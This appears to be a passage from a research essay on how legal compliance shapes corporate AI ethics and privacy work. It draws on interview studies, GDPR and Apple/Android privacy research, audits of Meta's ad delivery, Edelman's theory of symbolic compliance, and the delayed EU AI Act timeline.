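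The larger difference between the website owners and a product team is how much each must give up to comply. The owners could fix the fault easily, and Maass and colleagues chose it partly because owners had no reason to leave it alone. Among owners who used the researchers' online checking tool, the median time from first check to repair was a little over two hours. More than a third of the owners who became compliant did so by removing Google Analytics. A product team that must give up a feature or miss a quarterly target has far more reason to resist and to check the claim with a lawyer, so the gain from wording alone is probably smaller when compliance requires such sacrifices.

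Repetition could reduce the effect further. Most of these experiments used a single message, while an ethics worker makes the same kind of request to the same people for years. By the end of the German study, some owners had begun to recognise the researchers' messages and stopped reading them carefully. A product manager who hears every week that something is a legal requirement may also stop paying close attention.

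## Which problems a compliance approach leaves out

A legal argument helps only with problems that a law covers or soon will. Ethics workers who rely on it may win more disputes with product teams but do worse on all other problems. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result minimum viable ethics, meaning ethics work limited to what law or product quality can justify. The term is modeled on "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can usefully release.

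### Staff move to the problems that the law covers

One product manager, who worked mainly on fairness, said that if the work addresses no legal risk in the near or medium term and fairness would seriously harm the product's results, there is "just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." This leaves room for fairness work that does little harm to those results or that the law requires. The company drops the rest, which only its own values could justify. Ahlawat and colleagues cite eight of their 26 interviewees for a similar point, that an issue outside law and product quality has little chance unless a crisis happens to involve it.

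Three interviewees said that much of their team's work had shifted to legal compliance, leaving too few resources for explainability (showing people why a system produced a result) and user agency (the control people have over a system). One, who had worked on explainability before the shift, thought the team had lost its broader view of ethics. They said it was now doing the right thing for the business and for compliance, but "not for the people who are actually going to be using these products".

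The paper also lists these three people among those who warned product teams about lawsuits, so they did not oppose the legal argument. They had seen the law bring staff to some problems and then seen other problems left understaffed.

The interviews took place during a period of layoffs, so legal framing may not be the only cause. Five interviewees, including the one who had worked on explainability, described economic pressure that made ethics teams limit their ambitions. Compliance may have drawn people away from explainability, or it may have saved jobs that the company would otherwise have cut.

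The neglected work was still needed. Thirteen of the fifteen people McCormack and colleagues interviewed named explainability as a key challenge, and twelve named the risk of bias in AI systems. Six said their companies lacked systematic tests for bias, six said there was too little time or money for such work, and six saw a conflict between fairness and profit.

### Requests that ethics workers never make

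Ethics workers also narrow the agenda themselves. Ahlawat and colleagues found that they scale down their requests because they anticipate how a product team will respond. One had learned that product teams nearly always think about responsible AI at the end of development, so this person focused on repairs still possible at that point and spent less time recommending deeper changes such as collecting new data. Others worried about how the company would judge their performance if they spent months on a problem that affected few users.

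Choosing which changes to ask for is a sensible way for an ethics team to use limited influence, but it hides the other problems from senior managers. If the team asks for five changes and gets four, its record looks good, and nobody counts the ten it decided not to mention. Executives can then sincerely believe that they seldom refuse an ethical request.

Some ethics workers may not see this as a loss. Nine interviewees seemed to think that their main contribution was accurate analysis and that they lacked the background to make the final decision. People who think of their job this way have less reason to press for work that nobody has asked for.

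Narrowing can also lead to fixes that protect the company but harm other people. A company that sees ethics mainly as a source of risk can easily conclude that removing a subject is the safest choice. One interviewee described decisions to block or change an AI system's output whenever certain identity terms appeared. This lowers the risk of an offensive result, but it can also leave out the people those terms describe. At another company, executives wanted to reduce all civic and political content to keep users entertained, and an integrity team had to argue that some of it was valuable to society.

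### The legal minimum for a cookie banner

Yao and colleagues recorded a decision about a cookie banner at an online retailer in Germany. Staff disagreed about how to ask visitors for consent to tracking, and the dispute went up to management. According to the designer, managers told the team to do only the minimum necessary. The retailer had few returning customers and had to keep attracting new ones through channels such as Google, so it put its effort into a nicer shop and better sales campaigns.

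Even the minimum was hard to identify. The designer had read the GDPR and found general statements about users' access to their information, but no good examples of how to design for that access. Web accessibility was easier, because designers could find published examples of good and bad practice. Another designer relied on a personal sense of which information was sensitive.

Yao and colleagues argue that privacy laws made companies re-examine their use of data but also gave them a narrow framework, which led them to aim for minimal compliance. The first half of this claim has better support. The designer's account doesn't show that the law held the German shop back, because it gives no sign that the shop would have done more without the law, and the shop might have had no banner at all.

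### What "privacy" means to app developers

Mobile apps allow a comparison between strict and loose rules for the same kind of work. Apple reviews every iPhone app before selling it and can reject one that breaks its privacy rules. Google's Android platform was much more open in the period Katie Shilton and Daniel Greene studied. Although Apple is a private company, its review is a form of compliance-led ethics because rejection is a real penalty.

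Shilton and Greene, in *Because Privacy*, analysed 155 discussions of privacy from 2009 to 2015 on a forum for iPhone developers. Developers gave many reasons to respect privacy, including moral ones, but they appealed to Apple's authority most often and seldom mentioned governments. Their most common definition of privacy was close to Apple's, under which an app may collect data if it tells users and gets their consent.

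Apple's rules made developers talk about privacy. Discussions spiked in 2011, after the company published its first review guidelines in September 2010, and in most of that year's threads developers tried to work out what the guidelines meant. But they did not discuss other ideas of privacy, such as contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. Patients who tell a doctor about an illness expect the information to stay within their care. If an app sent that information to an advertiser after the patient tapped "agree", it would satisfy a rule about consent but still violate that expectation.

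Some people on the forum treated Apple's rules as their only obligation. A representative of an advertising network told a worried developer that anything Apple's policy allowed was "pretty safe from violating any privacy concerns". When Apple began to withdraw an identifier that apps had used to recognise individual phones, one developer replaced it with a scrambled version of another hardware number, which was just as unique. Apple's rule didn't name the replacement, though users who object to tracking would object to it too.

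Apple's rules narrowed the usual definition of privacy, but not every developer adopted the narrower view. Some questioned collecting any personal data without notice, and one who opposed gathering location data explained that this was a personal opinion unrelated to policy.

In *Linking Platforms, Practices, and Developer Ethics*, Shilton and Greene (2017) used an Android forum for comparison, sampling every third result from a search that returned 485. In earlier work, they had found that Android developers thought of privacy as a set of defences against threats ranging from nosy friends to Google itself. This definition is broader in one respect, because it treats the platform's owner as a possible threat. However, the Android forum also attracted hobbyists and consumers, so the difference may partly reflect who was posting.

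The Android approach also left out most phone users, who can't build their own privacy protections. Social Media Collective's *How do mobile devs make privacy work?* (2017), a summary of the research, describes a "Wild West" in which developers and highly skilled users built theirs. One developer was untroubled by privacy problems in Facebook's app because "I can just hack something better."

### Housing ads and education ads

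A company can extend a legally required fix beyond the problem that prompted it. Under its 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's owner, Meta, had to change how its system chooses who sees housing ads. The mix of people who see such an ad, by gender and estimated race, must now stay close to the mix of people eligible to see it. Meta then voluntarily applied the same system to ads for jobs and credit. Extending the system probably cost much less than building it, and both areas already had a history of government oversight.

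The compliance approach still left out education ads. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, bought pairs of ads on Meta, one for a for-profit college and one for a public university with similar admission standards. They aimed both ads at the same audience, half Black and half white. Meta's system showed the for-profit college's ad to relatively more Black users, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The skew grew when the researchers used ads like those the schools run. The skew matters because some for-profit colleges may leave their graduates worse off financially.

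This gap exists even though American law already protects people against discrimination in education. Meta had changed its system in the area where investigators and the Justice Department had built a case, and in two neighbouring areas. Which problems a product team works on may therefore depend more on which legal duties someone has enforced than on what the law covers.

The settlement also narrowed the problem within housing. It counts how many times an ad appears (impressions), not how many different people see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that a company could meet the target by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people, or by showing it less often to the group that had seen it most. When they ran the same ads with and without Meta's new system, the system reduced the imbalance that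 the settlement measures, but each ad reached fewer people for the same money. An alternative method that splits an ad's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost to the advertiser, but the settlement gave Meta no target for reach or cost.

Moats thinks that any attempt to act on a value will leave something out, and suggests asking how easily outsiders' complaints can reverse this narrowing. *The Narrowing of Values* describes a Finnish start-up that built public registers of the AI systems used by the cities of Helsinki and Amsterdam. The start-up began with a range of principles and settled on transparency, which came to mean that developers report information about their own systems. Teams that rely on shared values narrow their agendas too, as when engineers ruled a colleague's concern out of scope. The Meta case is fairly encouraging by Moats's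 test, because outside audits of housing and job ads helped bring about the legal action. An audit of education ads could do the same.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a company can reach these results without anyone in it being hostile to ethics. Suppose managers compare costs and benefits in dollars and give harm to users a weight, where 0 means ignoring the harm and 1 means counting a dollar of it as a dollar lost by the company.

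| Decision | Cost | Expected fine avoided | Harm to users averted | The company acts if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Write documentation that the law requires | $100,000 | $600,000 | Not counted | Always |
| (b) Make a fairness fix that no law covers | $100,000 | $0 | $500,000 | The weight is above 0.2 |
| (c) Make a real fix when a form satisfies the law | $180,000 more than the form | $0 more than the form | $400,000 | The weight is above 0.45 |

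In case (a), the company faces a 2% risk of a $30 million fine, an expected loss of $600,000. Documentation that removes this risk for $100,000 is worth paying for even if managers care nothing about users.

In case (b), the fix has no legal benefit, so the company compares its $100,000 cost with the $500,000 of harm it would prevent, multiplied by the weight the company gives that harm. The two are equal at a weight of 0.2. A company with a weight of 0.1 refuses the fix, although it would prevent five times as much harm as it costs. An ethics worker who knows the company would refuse may never propose the fix.

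In case (c), a $20,000 form removes all the legal risk, and the real fix costs $200,000. The real fix costs $180,000 more than the form and averts $400,000 of harm, so the company would choose it only if it gave that harm a weight above 0.45. With no law, the company would compare the full $200,000 with the harm, and the weight would have to exceed 0.5. A law that the form satisfies thus makes the real fix only slightly more attractive. If the regulator rejected the form and the expected fine were again $600,000, the company would make the real fix even at a weight of zero.

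When each decision is made independently, the law doesn't affect the fairness fix, which it doesn't cover. But if the ethics team has only $100,000 to spend, documentation competes with the fix. The fix then wins only if the weight multiplied by $500,000 exceeds $600,000, which means the weight must be above 1.2 and managers must care more about users' money than their own. At any weight between 0.2 and 1.2, the company would make the fix before the law takes effect but not afterwards. This is one possible explanation for what the three interviewees saw. A company could avoid the conflict by paying for compliance from a separate budget.

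In real decisions, harm to users seldom comes with a figure such as $500,000. Managers who leave unmeasured harm out of the calculation in effect give it a weight of zero, however important they believe it is.

### Is a narrow agenda better than an ignored one?

Defenders of compliance can reply that a few duties a company carries out protect people better than many it ignores. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation whose governance team had written templates, step-by-step workflows and training modules for responsible AI. Staff largely ignored the assessment templates, and one team filled them in afterwards only to show clients that it had complied. When asked about possible concerns with a project, a data scientist immediately said there were none.

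Apple's developers had a narrow idea of privacy that a reviewer enforced, but their apps were less likely than Android apps to share personal data. In a 2015 study that Shilton and Greene cite, 49% of the Android apps tested shared information that could identify a person, compared with 25% of the iPhone apps. For location, the figures were 73% and 47%. The study didn't assign developers to platforms at random, though, and Apple's technical restrictions may have reduced sharing as much as its rules did.

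The reply assumes that companies carry out the short list. But in the workshop that *Engaged AI Governance* describes, staff documented their system superficially when they saw the documents as proof for outsiders. A narrow agenda can therefore be as neglected as a broad one.

The effect on users also depends on what the company was doing before the law. If it was already ignoring explainability and user agency, users lose nothing from a law on documentation or ad delivery. If it was making progress on these problems and moved the staff involved to compliance work, users may be worse off. Ahlawat and colleagues want broader and more specific law, with standards for accuracy, fairness and explainability and real consequences for breaking them. Deng and colleagues add that regulation should help organisations build the capacity to do the work, as well as governing models and documents. That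 could reduce the conflict, since people hired for one legal duty may be able to help with problems the law doesn't cover.

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure harm to users from both the problems a law covers and those it doesn't, before and after it takes effect, and compare the results with those of similar companies the law does not apply to. If the uncovered problems grew worse, the law would have displaced useful work. If they stayed the same, any improvement in the covered ones would be a net gain. The uncovered problems might even improve, given the link between GDPR experience and ethical principles among start-ups. Counting staff would not be enough, because a large explainability team may never have changed a product.

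Outsiders could do some of this without a company's cooperation. They could use paired ads to track bias in how Meta delivers housing, job, credit and education ads through the next change in its legal duties. Nobody can do this for the 2022 settlement. The 2024 audit was the first to examine racial bias in the delivery of education ads, so we can't tell whether their delivery became fairer, stayed the same or got worse while Meta was repairing the other three kinds.

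## How compliance becomes paperwork, and when it does not

A legal duty can draw staff away from problems it doesn't cover, and it can also fail to fix the problem it was written for. A company may write the policy, appoint the officer and file the assessment without changing the product. Researchers call this symbolic compliance, meaning policies, forms and offices that signal obedience to a law without achieving its purpose. Ethics workers may find it harder to challenge than open neglect, because the company can show that it did everything its lawyers asked.

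The best-known explanation comes from Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law who wanted to know why American workplaces were still so unequal fifty years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Edelman's 2016 book, *Working Law*, argues that when a law is vague, courts come to base their view of what it requires on companies' own practices, a process Edelman calls legal endogeneity.

### From a vague duty to a court ruling

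*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) sets out Edelman's argument in six stages, starting with the law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, but it doesn't define discrimination or specify how courts should recognise it.

Someone inside each company then has to decide what the law requires. Edelman found that human resources staff and company lawyers mostly tried to reduce the risk of lawsuits, which is not the same as removing bias. They wrote anti-discrimination policies, appointed diversity officers, ran training and set up complaint procedures. Professionals at other companies copied these measures, so employers ended up with similar programs.

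Compliance structures can do good. A fair complaint procedure, for example, gives employees a hearing, which matters a lot to them. But these structures are merely symbolic if the diversity officer has no power or the review board rejects every complaint.

In the fourth stage, which Edelman calls managerialization, people apply the law within the structure. Suppose an employee believes that a manager refused her a promotion because she is a woman. She goes to the diversity officer, who may ask for proof and pass the case to an in-house team. These people all work for the company and decide what the law means in her case without the safeguards of a court. If she sues, the company's lawyers can cite the procedure in its defence. Many employees never sue, because the procedure wears them down or they take its existence as a sign that the company treats people fairly.

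Courts complete the process when they accept a company's procedures as proof of compliance. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court held that having a grievance procedure did not by itself protect an employer from a sexual harassment claim, but suggested that a better procedure might. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), it made this a formal defence, allowing an employer to argue that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedure. Edelman found that judges in discrimination cases at first only mentioned companies' policies and grievance procedures, then treated them as relevant evidence. Eventually, some judges accepted their mere presence as proof that a company had not discriminated.

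The evidence for this last stage is fairly direct, because judges explain their reasoning in published opinions. The evidence that empty procedures perpetuate inequality is weaker because, as Waldman acknowledges, workplaces may remain unequal for many reasons. Courts also don't defer to companies in every field. For example, judges applying the sentencing guidelines have rarely given a convicted organisation credit for its compliance programme.

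### Privacy staff and their records

Waldman argues that privacy law is following the same pattern. The GDPR requires privacy "by design and by default" without making clear what a designer should do. It requires "explicit" consent for sensitive data and "unambiguous" consent for other data, and Waldman found no official document explaining what makes consent explicit. The law also requires records and impact assessments. In Waldman's view, privacy is vulnerable because the law combines vague goals with specific paperwork, so a company that is unsure how to reach the goals can still complete the paperwork.

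Staff then have to interpret the law. In the GDPR, "risk" mainly means risk to the people whose data a company uses, and the lawyers and privacy professionals Waldman spoke to at two industry conferences knew this. But a deputy general counsel said that many programmes he had seen were based more on "organizational risks", such as fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. The GDPR tells companies to collect only the data they need, which protects users, but a team that sees this rule as a risk to the company will look for the smallest change that keeps regulators away.

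Ethics workers find legal arguments very useful, and Waldman accepts that the threat of fines gives privacy staff a say in senior decisions. But executives respond to these arguments because they believe the company is in danger, so they may reasonably conclude that the job is done once the company is safe.

Lawyers and privacy staff at three large American technology companies told Waldman that they often used checklists, partly to simplify people's responsibilities. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us." An honest company would keep such a log too, since the GDPR requires records, so their agreement alone doesn't show that these companies protected privacy poorly. The manager's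 remark is better evidence because it shows a team treating the privacy review as permission to proceed.

Waldman's main example of Edelman's last stage, deference, is the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). After a 2011 settlement, the FTC required Google to have an independent assessor report on its privacy programme roughly every two years. Waldman read a redacted copy of the first report and found that it cited Google's own answers and statements to support its conclusions. The assessor may have examined more than the redacted copy shows. Still, a company that supplies both the goals and the evidence for its own assessment has a good chance of passing. Waldman describes deference in privacy law as under way but incomplete, and thinks regulators can still reverse it.

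Small samples and timing limit these findings. Waldman interviewed the former Google staff in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, so the interviews can't show how it affected product teams. Waldman also used vendors' marketing, which is better evidence of what companies want to buy than of how they behave. The article doesn't compare harm to users at companies with empty programmes and companies with serious ones.

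Waldman's later book, *Industry Unbound* (2021), draws on broader evidence, from nearly four years of interviews, surveys and observation. According to a review in Jotwell, the book shows how companies limit the influence of well-meaning privacy staff and turn their work towards data collection. Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, praised it on the blog TeachPrivacy but disagreed with part of it, arguing that many privacy laws and company programmes are generally good. Employees who learn from Waldman's critique that a form isn't enough still need to know what would be.

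Companies' habits may also shape new laws before any court hears a case. In *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* (2022), Waldman counted eleven proposals for comprehensive privacy law in Congress over about four years, and 39 bills in 28 states. Nearly all combined rights for individuals with internal compliance duties for companies. Waldman argues that people who fill in impact assessments year after year come to equate them with privacy law, and legislators then write the habit into statutes. A simpler explanation is that legislators copied the GDPR and California's law. Waldman replies that some of these practices are older than both laws, but the similarity of the bills can't show which explanation is right.

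### The case of "legitimate interests"

The GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground shows how far the theory fits one real duty. It lets a company use personal data without consent if the company has a legitimate interest, the use is necessary for that interest, and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

Regulators disagreed about what counts as a legitimate interest. According to a summary on JD Supra, the Dutch data protection authority ruled out purely commercial interests, such as maximising profit or tracking customers' buying behaviour, while the British regulator took a broader view and earlier EU guidance had accepted some kinds of marketing.

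Advertising companies took advantage of the uncertainty. Digiday's *'Legitimate interest is a stopgap'*, an interview with an anonymous advertising technology executive, reports that many vendors with no direct relationship to consumers were relying on legitimate interest as their legal ground, at great risk. One anonymous source can't show how common such doubts were, but the headline suggests that at least one insider saw the legal argument as temporary cover.

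An invented example shows how the remaining stages could follow. A free music app wants to use listening histories to target advertisements. A company lawyer writes a form with one question for each test. The product manager answers that advertisements pay for the service, that targeting is necessary because other advertisements earn less, and that listeners expect advertisements in a free app. These answers are plausible, but nobody has asked listeners what they expect. The next product manager copies the answers. After a year or two, when people at the company ask whether they have a legitimate interest, they mean whether someone has filled in the form.

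Compliance would be reduced to paperwork if regulators accepted the form as proof, but the record so far is mixed. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the Dutch tennis association, that a commercial interest can be legitimate, which is closer to the industry's reading than to the Dutch regulator's. But the court was interpreting the law, and it did not defer to a company's paperwork. According to Inside Privacy's *Five Key Takeaways from Recent EU Developments on the GDPR’s Legitimate Interests* (2024), the court has consistently required companies to pass all three tests, so the listeners' interests still count.

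Timing gave companies more influence than deference did. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, adopted draft guidelines on this legal ground in October 2024, more than six years after the GDPR began to apply. It later published a digest of regulators' decisions (EDPB, 2026). Before the guidelines, companies had to rely largely on a 2014 opinion, conflicting national views and their own lawyers. Waldman calls this a first-mover advantage because a company can establish its reading of a vague term years before any authority rules on it.

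### Fairness tools and privacy "by design"

Responsible AI work can also become paperwork, even where no court is involved, because companies turn their own principles into tools and forms. A fairness toolkit is software that measures whether a model treats groups of people differently and offers ways to reduce the gap. In a 2023 paper, Agathe Balayn and colleagues examined whether these toolkits create "a checkbox culture". They gave 30 machine learning practitioners a model to develop and asked about their choices. The toolkits had both good and bad effects on practice, and much depended on the person and the organisation.

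A toolkit narrows engineers' attention when they start from the measurements it offers. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research in which practitioners adapted their systems to a toolkit's metrics even though the metrics didn't suit those systems. Comparing approval rates between men and women is useful for a loan model, but a chatbot doesn't approve anything. If a team finds a way to compute the number for a chatbot anyway, it will have a fairness result but learn little from it about what the chatbot says to women.

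Documentation can lose its purpose in a similar way. Developers at the start-up described in *Engaged AI Governance* said the EU AI Act's technical documentation had "negligible" value beyond compliance. They also resisted the Act's formal risk management process, which they saw as a rigid extra that served auditors, since they already looked for risks when they tested, debugged and reviewed code. Their objection is partly fair, but informal checks leave little for an outsider to inspect, and a regulator can't rely on a company's word that its engineers are careful.

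Designers have the opposite problem, because their duties come with too little detail. For *Privacy Starts with UI*, Maloku, Klymenko and colleagues (2026) interviewed fifteen people, mostly in Europe, who design, build or study user interfaces. Nearly all admitted some uncertainty about privacy work, and some described guessing or borrowing from competitors. Legal documents might require them to give users control without specifying what that should look like on a screen. One "just waited around to hear back from legal". Others had seen teams paste legal text into a pop-up window at the last minute. Maloku and colleagues conclude that designers fell back on minimal compliance when they had no translation of the legal requirements into design terms.

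These designers were probably more typical than the committed ones Yao and colleagues interviewed. One said that nearly all of his designer friends paid no attention to privacy. But another wanted "some sort of checklist" of possible actions, with the option to read more about each. A checklist can therefore help a designer begin, but it does harm when completing it ends the discussion, as it apparently did for the manager at Google.

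### Where open-ended duties went deeper

Edelman and Waldman treat vague law as an opening for companies to turn compliance into paperwork. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan came close to the opposite view in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which compares corporate privacy practice in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found the strongest practice in Germany and the United States, where legal requirements were more ambiguous. The more rule-bound systems in France and Spain tended to produce compliance procedures with less influence on the rest of the business.

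Open-ended duties worked well when combined with active regulators and strong privacy officers. A company can tell when it has met a detailed rule, but if it faces a broad standard that the regulator is likely to enforce in new ways, it has to keep asking what the regulator or the public will object to next. It needs someone senior enough to answer that question and to be heard before a product is finished.

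According to Waldman's summary, the American privacy officers in this research saw legal rules as a minimum. Several described themselves as stewards of people's data, with a responsibility to consumers. This is a values-led view of a job that exists largely because of legal risk.

Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers interviewed. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field, while Waldman also spoke to engineers, outside vendors and less senior compliance staff. Waldman's earlier research found that privacy officers tended to think of privacy as a matter of trust. Many engineers thought of it as giving users choices, made privacy decisions case by case and often put speed first. Both accounts could therefore be true of one company, where the privacy officer may sincerely aim beyond the law while the engineers treat privacy as a sign-off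 they have to wait for.

Conditions outside the company explain more of the difference. Waldman blames both procedural and vague rules, and Bamberger and Mulligan also found that detailed rules led to procedure. The two accounts therefore agree about laws that mainly demand forms, but differ over what happens under vague laws. Staff have little reason to look beyond the company's records if the regulator accepts them. If the regulator instead investigates what the company did with people's data, good records offer less protection when the product is bad.

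The evidence on the United States still conflicts. Bamberger and Mulligan ranked American privacy practice among the strongest, while Waldman found much of it hollow, although the FTC was the regulator in both studies. Waldman notes that the agency averaged only about ten privacy cases a year and seldom explained terms such as "adequate" notice. Practice may have worsened between the two studies, as Edelman's theory would predict, or the leading companies may never have been representative. Neither study measured what happened to users, so a company with a powerful privacy officer and a harmful product could look strong in one and weak in the other.

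Bamberger and Mulligan did their research before the GDPR applied, when national laws differed more. Germany, France and Spain now share the same main text, so a better test is possible. If researchers repeated the comparison and still found deeper practice in Germany, regulators and privacy officers would explain the difference better than the wording of the law does. The AI Act will need a similar study, because its high-risk duties combine broad goals, such as reducing discrimination, with extensive documentation.

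### Bringing professional judgment into legal duties

If compliance becomes paperwork when staff can't see what a duty is for, one remedy is to let the people who build products help decide how to meet it. Several groups have tried this. Edyta Bogucka and colleagues (2024) designed an impact assessment template with developers and compliance experts. Sekwenz, Simons and Wundsam (2025), in *Prototyping Compliance*, asked designers to examine a duty in the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms deal with illegal content. Maloku and colleagues turned their interviews into a catalogue of privacy designs, and *Engaged AI Governance* reports on a workshop on the AI Act inside a company.

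| Study | Who took part | What they produced | Use in a real product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Engaged AI Governance* | Eight staff of one AI start-up | Actions to meet 14 requirements of the AI Act | Researchers tracked three actions, over eight weeks |
| Bogucka and colleagues | 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts | A template for impact assessment reports | One trial report, on an AI meeting assistant |
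| Maloku and colleagues | 11 people in two workshops | A catalogue of eight privacy design patterns | None reported |
| Sekwenz and colleagues | Nine designers | A critique of a screen for reporting illegal content | None |

The start-up workshop provides the most detail about what happens when a team works directly with the law's requirements. Simon Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer and one of the two researchers, extracted the requirements from the Act. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes on them. In three groups, they noted what the team already did and suggested ways to meet each requirement. Then everyone placed the suggestions on a chart of effort against impact.

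Some requirements matched work the team already wanted to do. The Act requires certain systems to log events automatically. The developers had been planning a tool that records each step their AI takes, because customers' error reports were often incomplete. They installed one tool for both purposes. Other requirements described what the product already did. For example, an audit confirmed that its labels and opening messages told users they were dealing with AI, so the team only had to write this down.

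Participants rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, a corner of their chart labelled the "Money Pit". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos think staff rated requirements by who benefits. Those that helped users or developers scored well, and those that mainly helped auditors scored badly. Legal uncertainty made matters worse, because the company builds on other firms' models and couldn't tell which data duties applied to it, and the simplified documentation form that the Act promises to small companies had not yet appeared.

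According to the workshop study, staff treated documentation superficially partly because of how they understood its purpose. A manager can present documentation as a way to understand and improve the system, or as proof for outsiders. This suggests that naming the law without explaining its purpose invites box-ticking. It also fits the 1999 finding that compliance measures work better where employees see a programme as values-led. But the workshop did not test the two descriptions against each other. Staff were reacting to different requirements, some of which really were more useful to them.

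Conditions at the start-up were also favourable. Managers supported the project, the company already held two international certifications, and none of its products counted as high-risk under the Act, so it was preparing for duties that didn't yet bind it. Participants answered questions from a colleague who wanted the project to succeed, although an outside researcher helped to run the session. The team had planned the logging tool, the clearest change to the company's systems, before the workshop. Even afterwards, seven of the eight participants agreed that governance requirements competed with product quality for time and resources.

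Bogucka and colleagues designed a template for AI assessment reports. They based it on the AI Act and two widely used frameworks for managing AI risks, revised it with practitioners and compliance experts, and used it to write a report on an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company. In a study, eight practitioners and five compliance experts thought the report contained what an assessment needs. They imagined using the template both while designing an AI system, when it could still change the product, and just before release. However, the study collected opinions and did not follow a team using the template under a deadline.

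Designers complained that legal documents never show them what to build. The privacy catalogue addresses this by pairing each pattern with visual examples and legal principles, and a companion library contains components designers can copy into their own work. In a survey, the eleven workshop participants mostly agreed that the catalogue was useful. Several had little design experience, and two were students. Some participants wanted a clearer connection to the law, which suggests that a design library can't replace legal advice.

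Ready-made components also carry a risk that follows from Edelman's theory. If thousands of designers copy the same consent screen, regulators may come to treat it as the standard form of consent. That would be an improvement if the screen is good, but it would be hard to correct if users learn to click through it.

Sekwenz and colleagues started from a legal duty that specifies a result for the user. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content through a system that is "easy to access" and "user-friendly". In December 2024, nine designers spent an hour and a half testing screens modelled on Facebook's reporting process. Some played a worried father, and others played a lawyer whose organisation has official status as a "trusted flagger" of illegal content. Four knew nothing about the Act, and the other five were only somewhat familiar with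 it.

They found many faults without legal training. The option to report was buried under several layers, especially on a phone. Categories such as "hate crime" were not explained, and users got no sign that anyone had received their report. The father and the lawyer had to follow the same steps. One designer thought the system sounded as if it was "talking to a lawyer" when the person using it had just suffered harm. A platform with a process like this could still truthfully tell a regulator that it has a reporting system.

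The workshop is evidence that designers can recognise a failure, but only a hint that they could get a company to fix it, because it did not redesign a live product or measure whether more people would complete a report. It does show how a regulator could check more than paperwork. Deng and colleagues ask for regulation that puts substantive accountability ahead of procedure, and anyone can check whether a reporting tool is "easy to access". A regulator could show twenty people an illegal post on a phone and count how many manage to report it.

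## What happens when the law is delayed, weak or voluntary

A regulator can test a platform's reporting tool only because the platform already has a legal duty. Ethics workers also rely on a legal duty when they tell a product team that the law requires a repair. For this to work, the team has to believe that the rule will take effect, that it covers the product and that somebody will enforce it. If a product manager doubts any of these, the ethics worker has to go back to persuading people.

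### Will the rule arrive?

Companies act on laws that don't bind them yet. Deng and colleagues found many studies in which the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, create responsible AI jobs and pay for governance before any regulator could punish them. They suggest lawmakers could use this effect deliberately. Their review ends in August 2025, three months before the European Commission proposed delaying part of the AI Act, so it describes companies that still had reason to expect the Act to take effect on schedule.

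Many other companies had not started to comply with the Act. Forkast cites a September 2024 survey by Deloitte Legal Germany, in which 53.8% of 500 AI decision-makers had taken no steps. The Act had entered into force only a month earlier, and most of its high-risk duties were almost two years away. Interviews with responsible AI staff mostly cover companies that hired such staff, which may be why their findings look more encouraging.

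The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates.

| Date | What begins to apply | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the start of enforcement | Unchanged |
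| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent | Added in 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, exam scoring and credit | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 |

The postponement happened partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows the EU's official standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Eleven of the fifteen people McCormack and colleagues interviewed complained about the lack of AI-specific standards, so a team that wanted to prepare often had little to work from.

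Companies had also lobbied for more time. In mid-2025, 50 European business leaders asked for a two-year postponement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025). Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that American technology firms called the rules unclear and that Germany wanted exemptions for industrial AI. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch criticised the proposals, telling Euronews in *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that someone could lose out on a loan because of a biased model without knowing it.

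Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement from the opposite direction, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has moved the date but left most of the burden in place, so a company that stops preparing will face much the same work in 2027.

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, as Fazlioglu recounts in *Rewriting the rules of AI*. For almost six months, companies had a legal deadline in August 2026 and a strong hint that it would be postponed. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* that the proposal was slowing companies' spending on compliance and unsettling the new profession of AI governance. Experts also warned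 that companies might do better to prepare anyway, because early movers gain an advantage.

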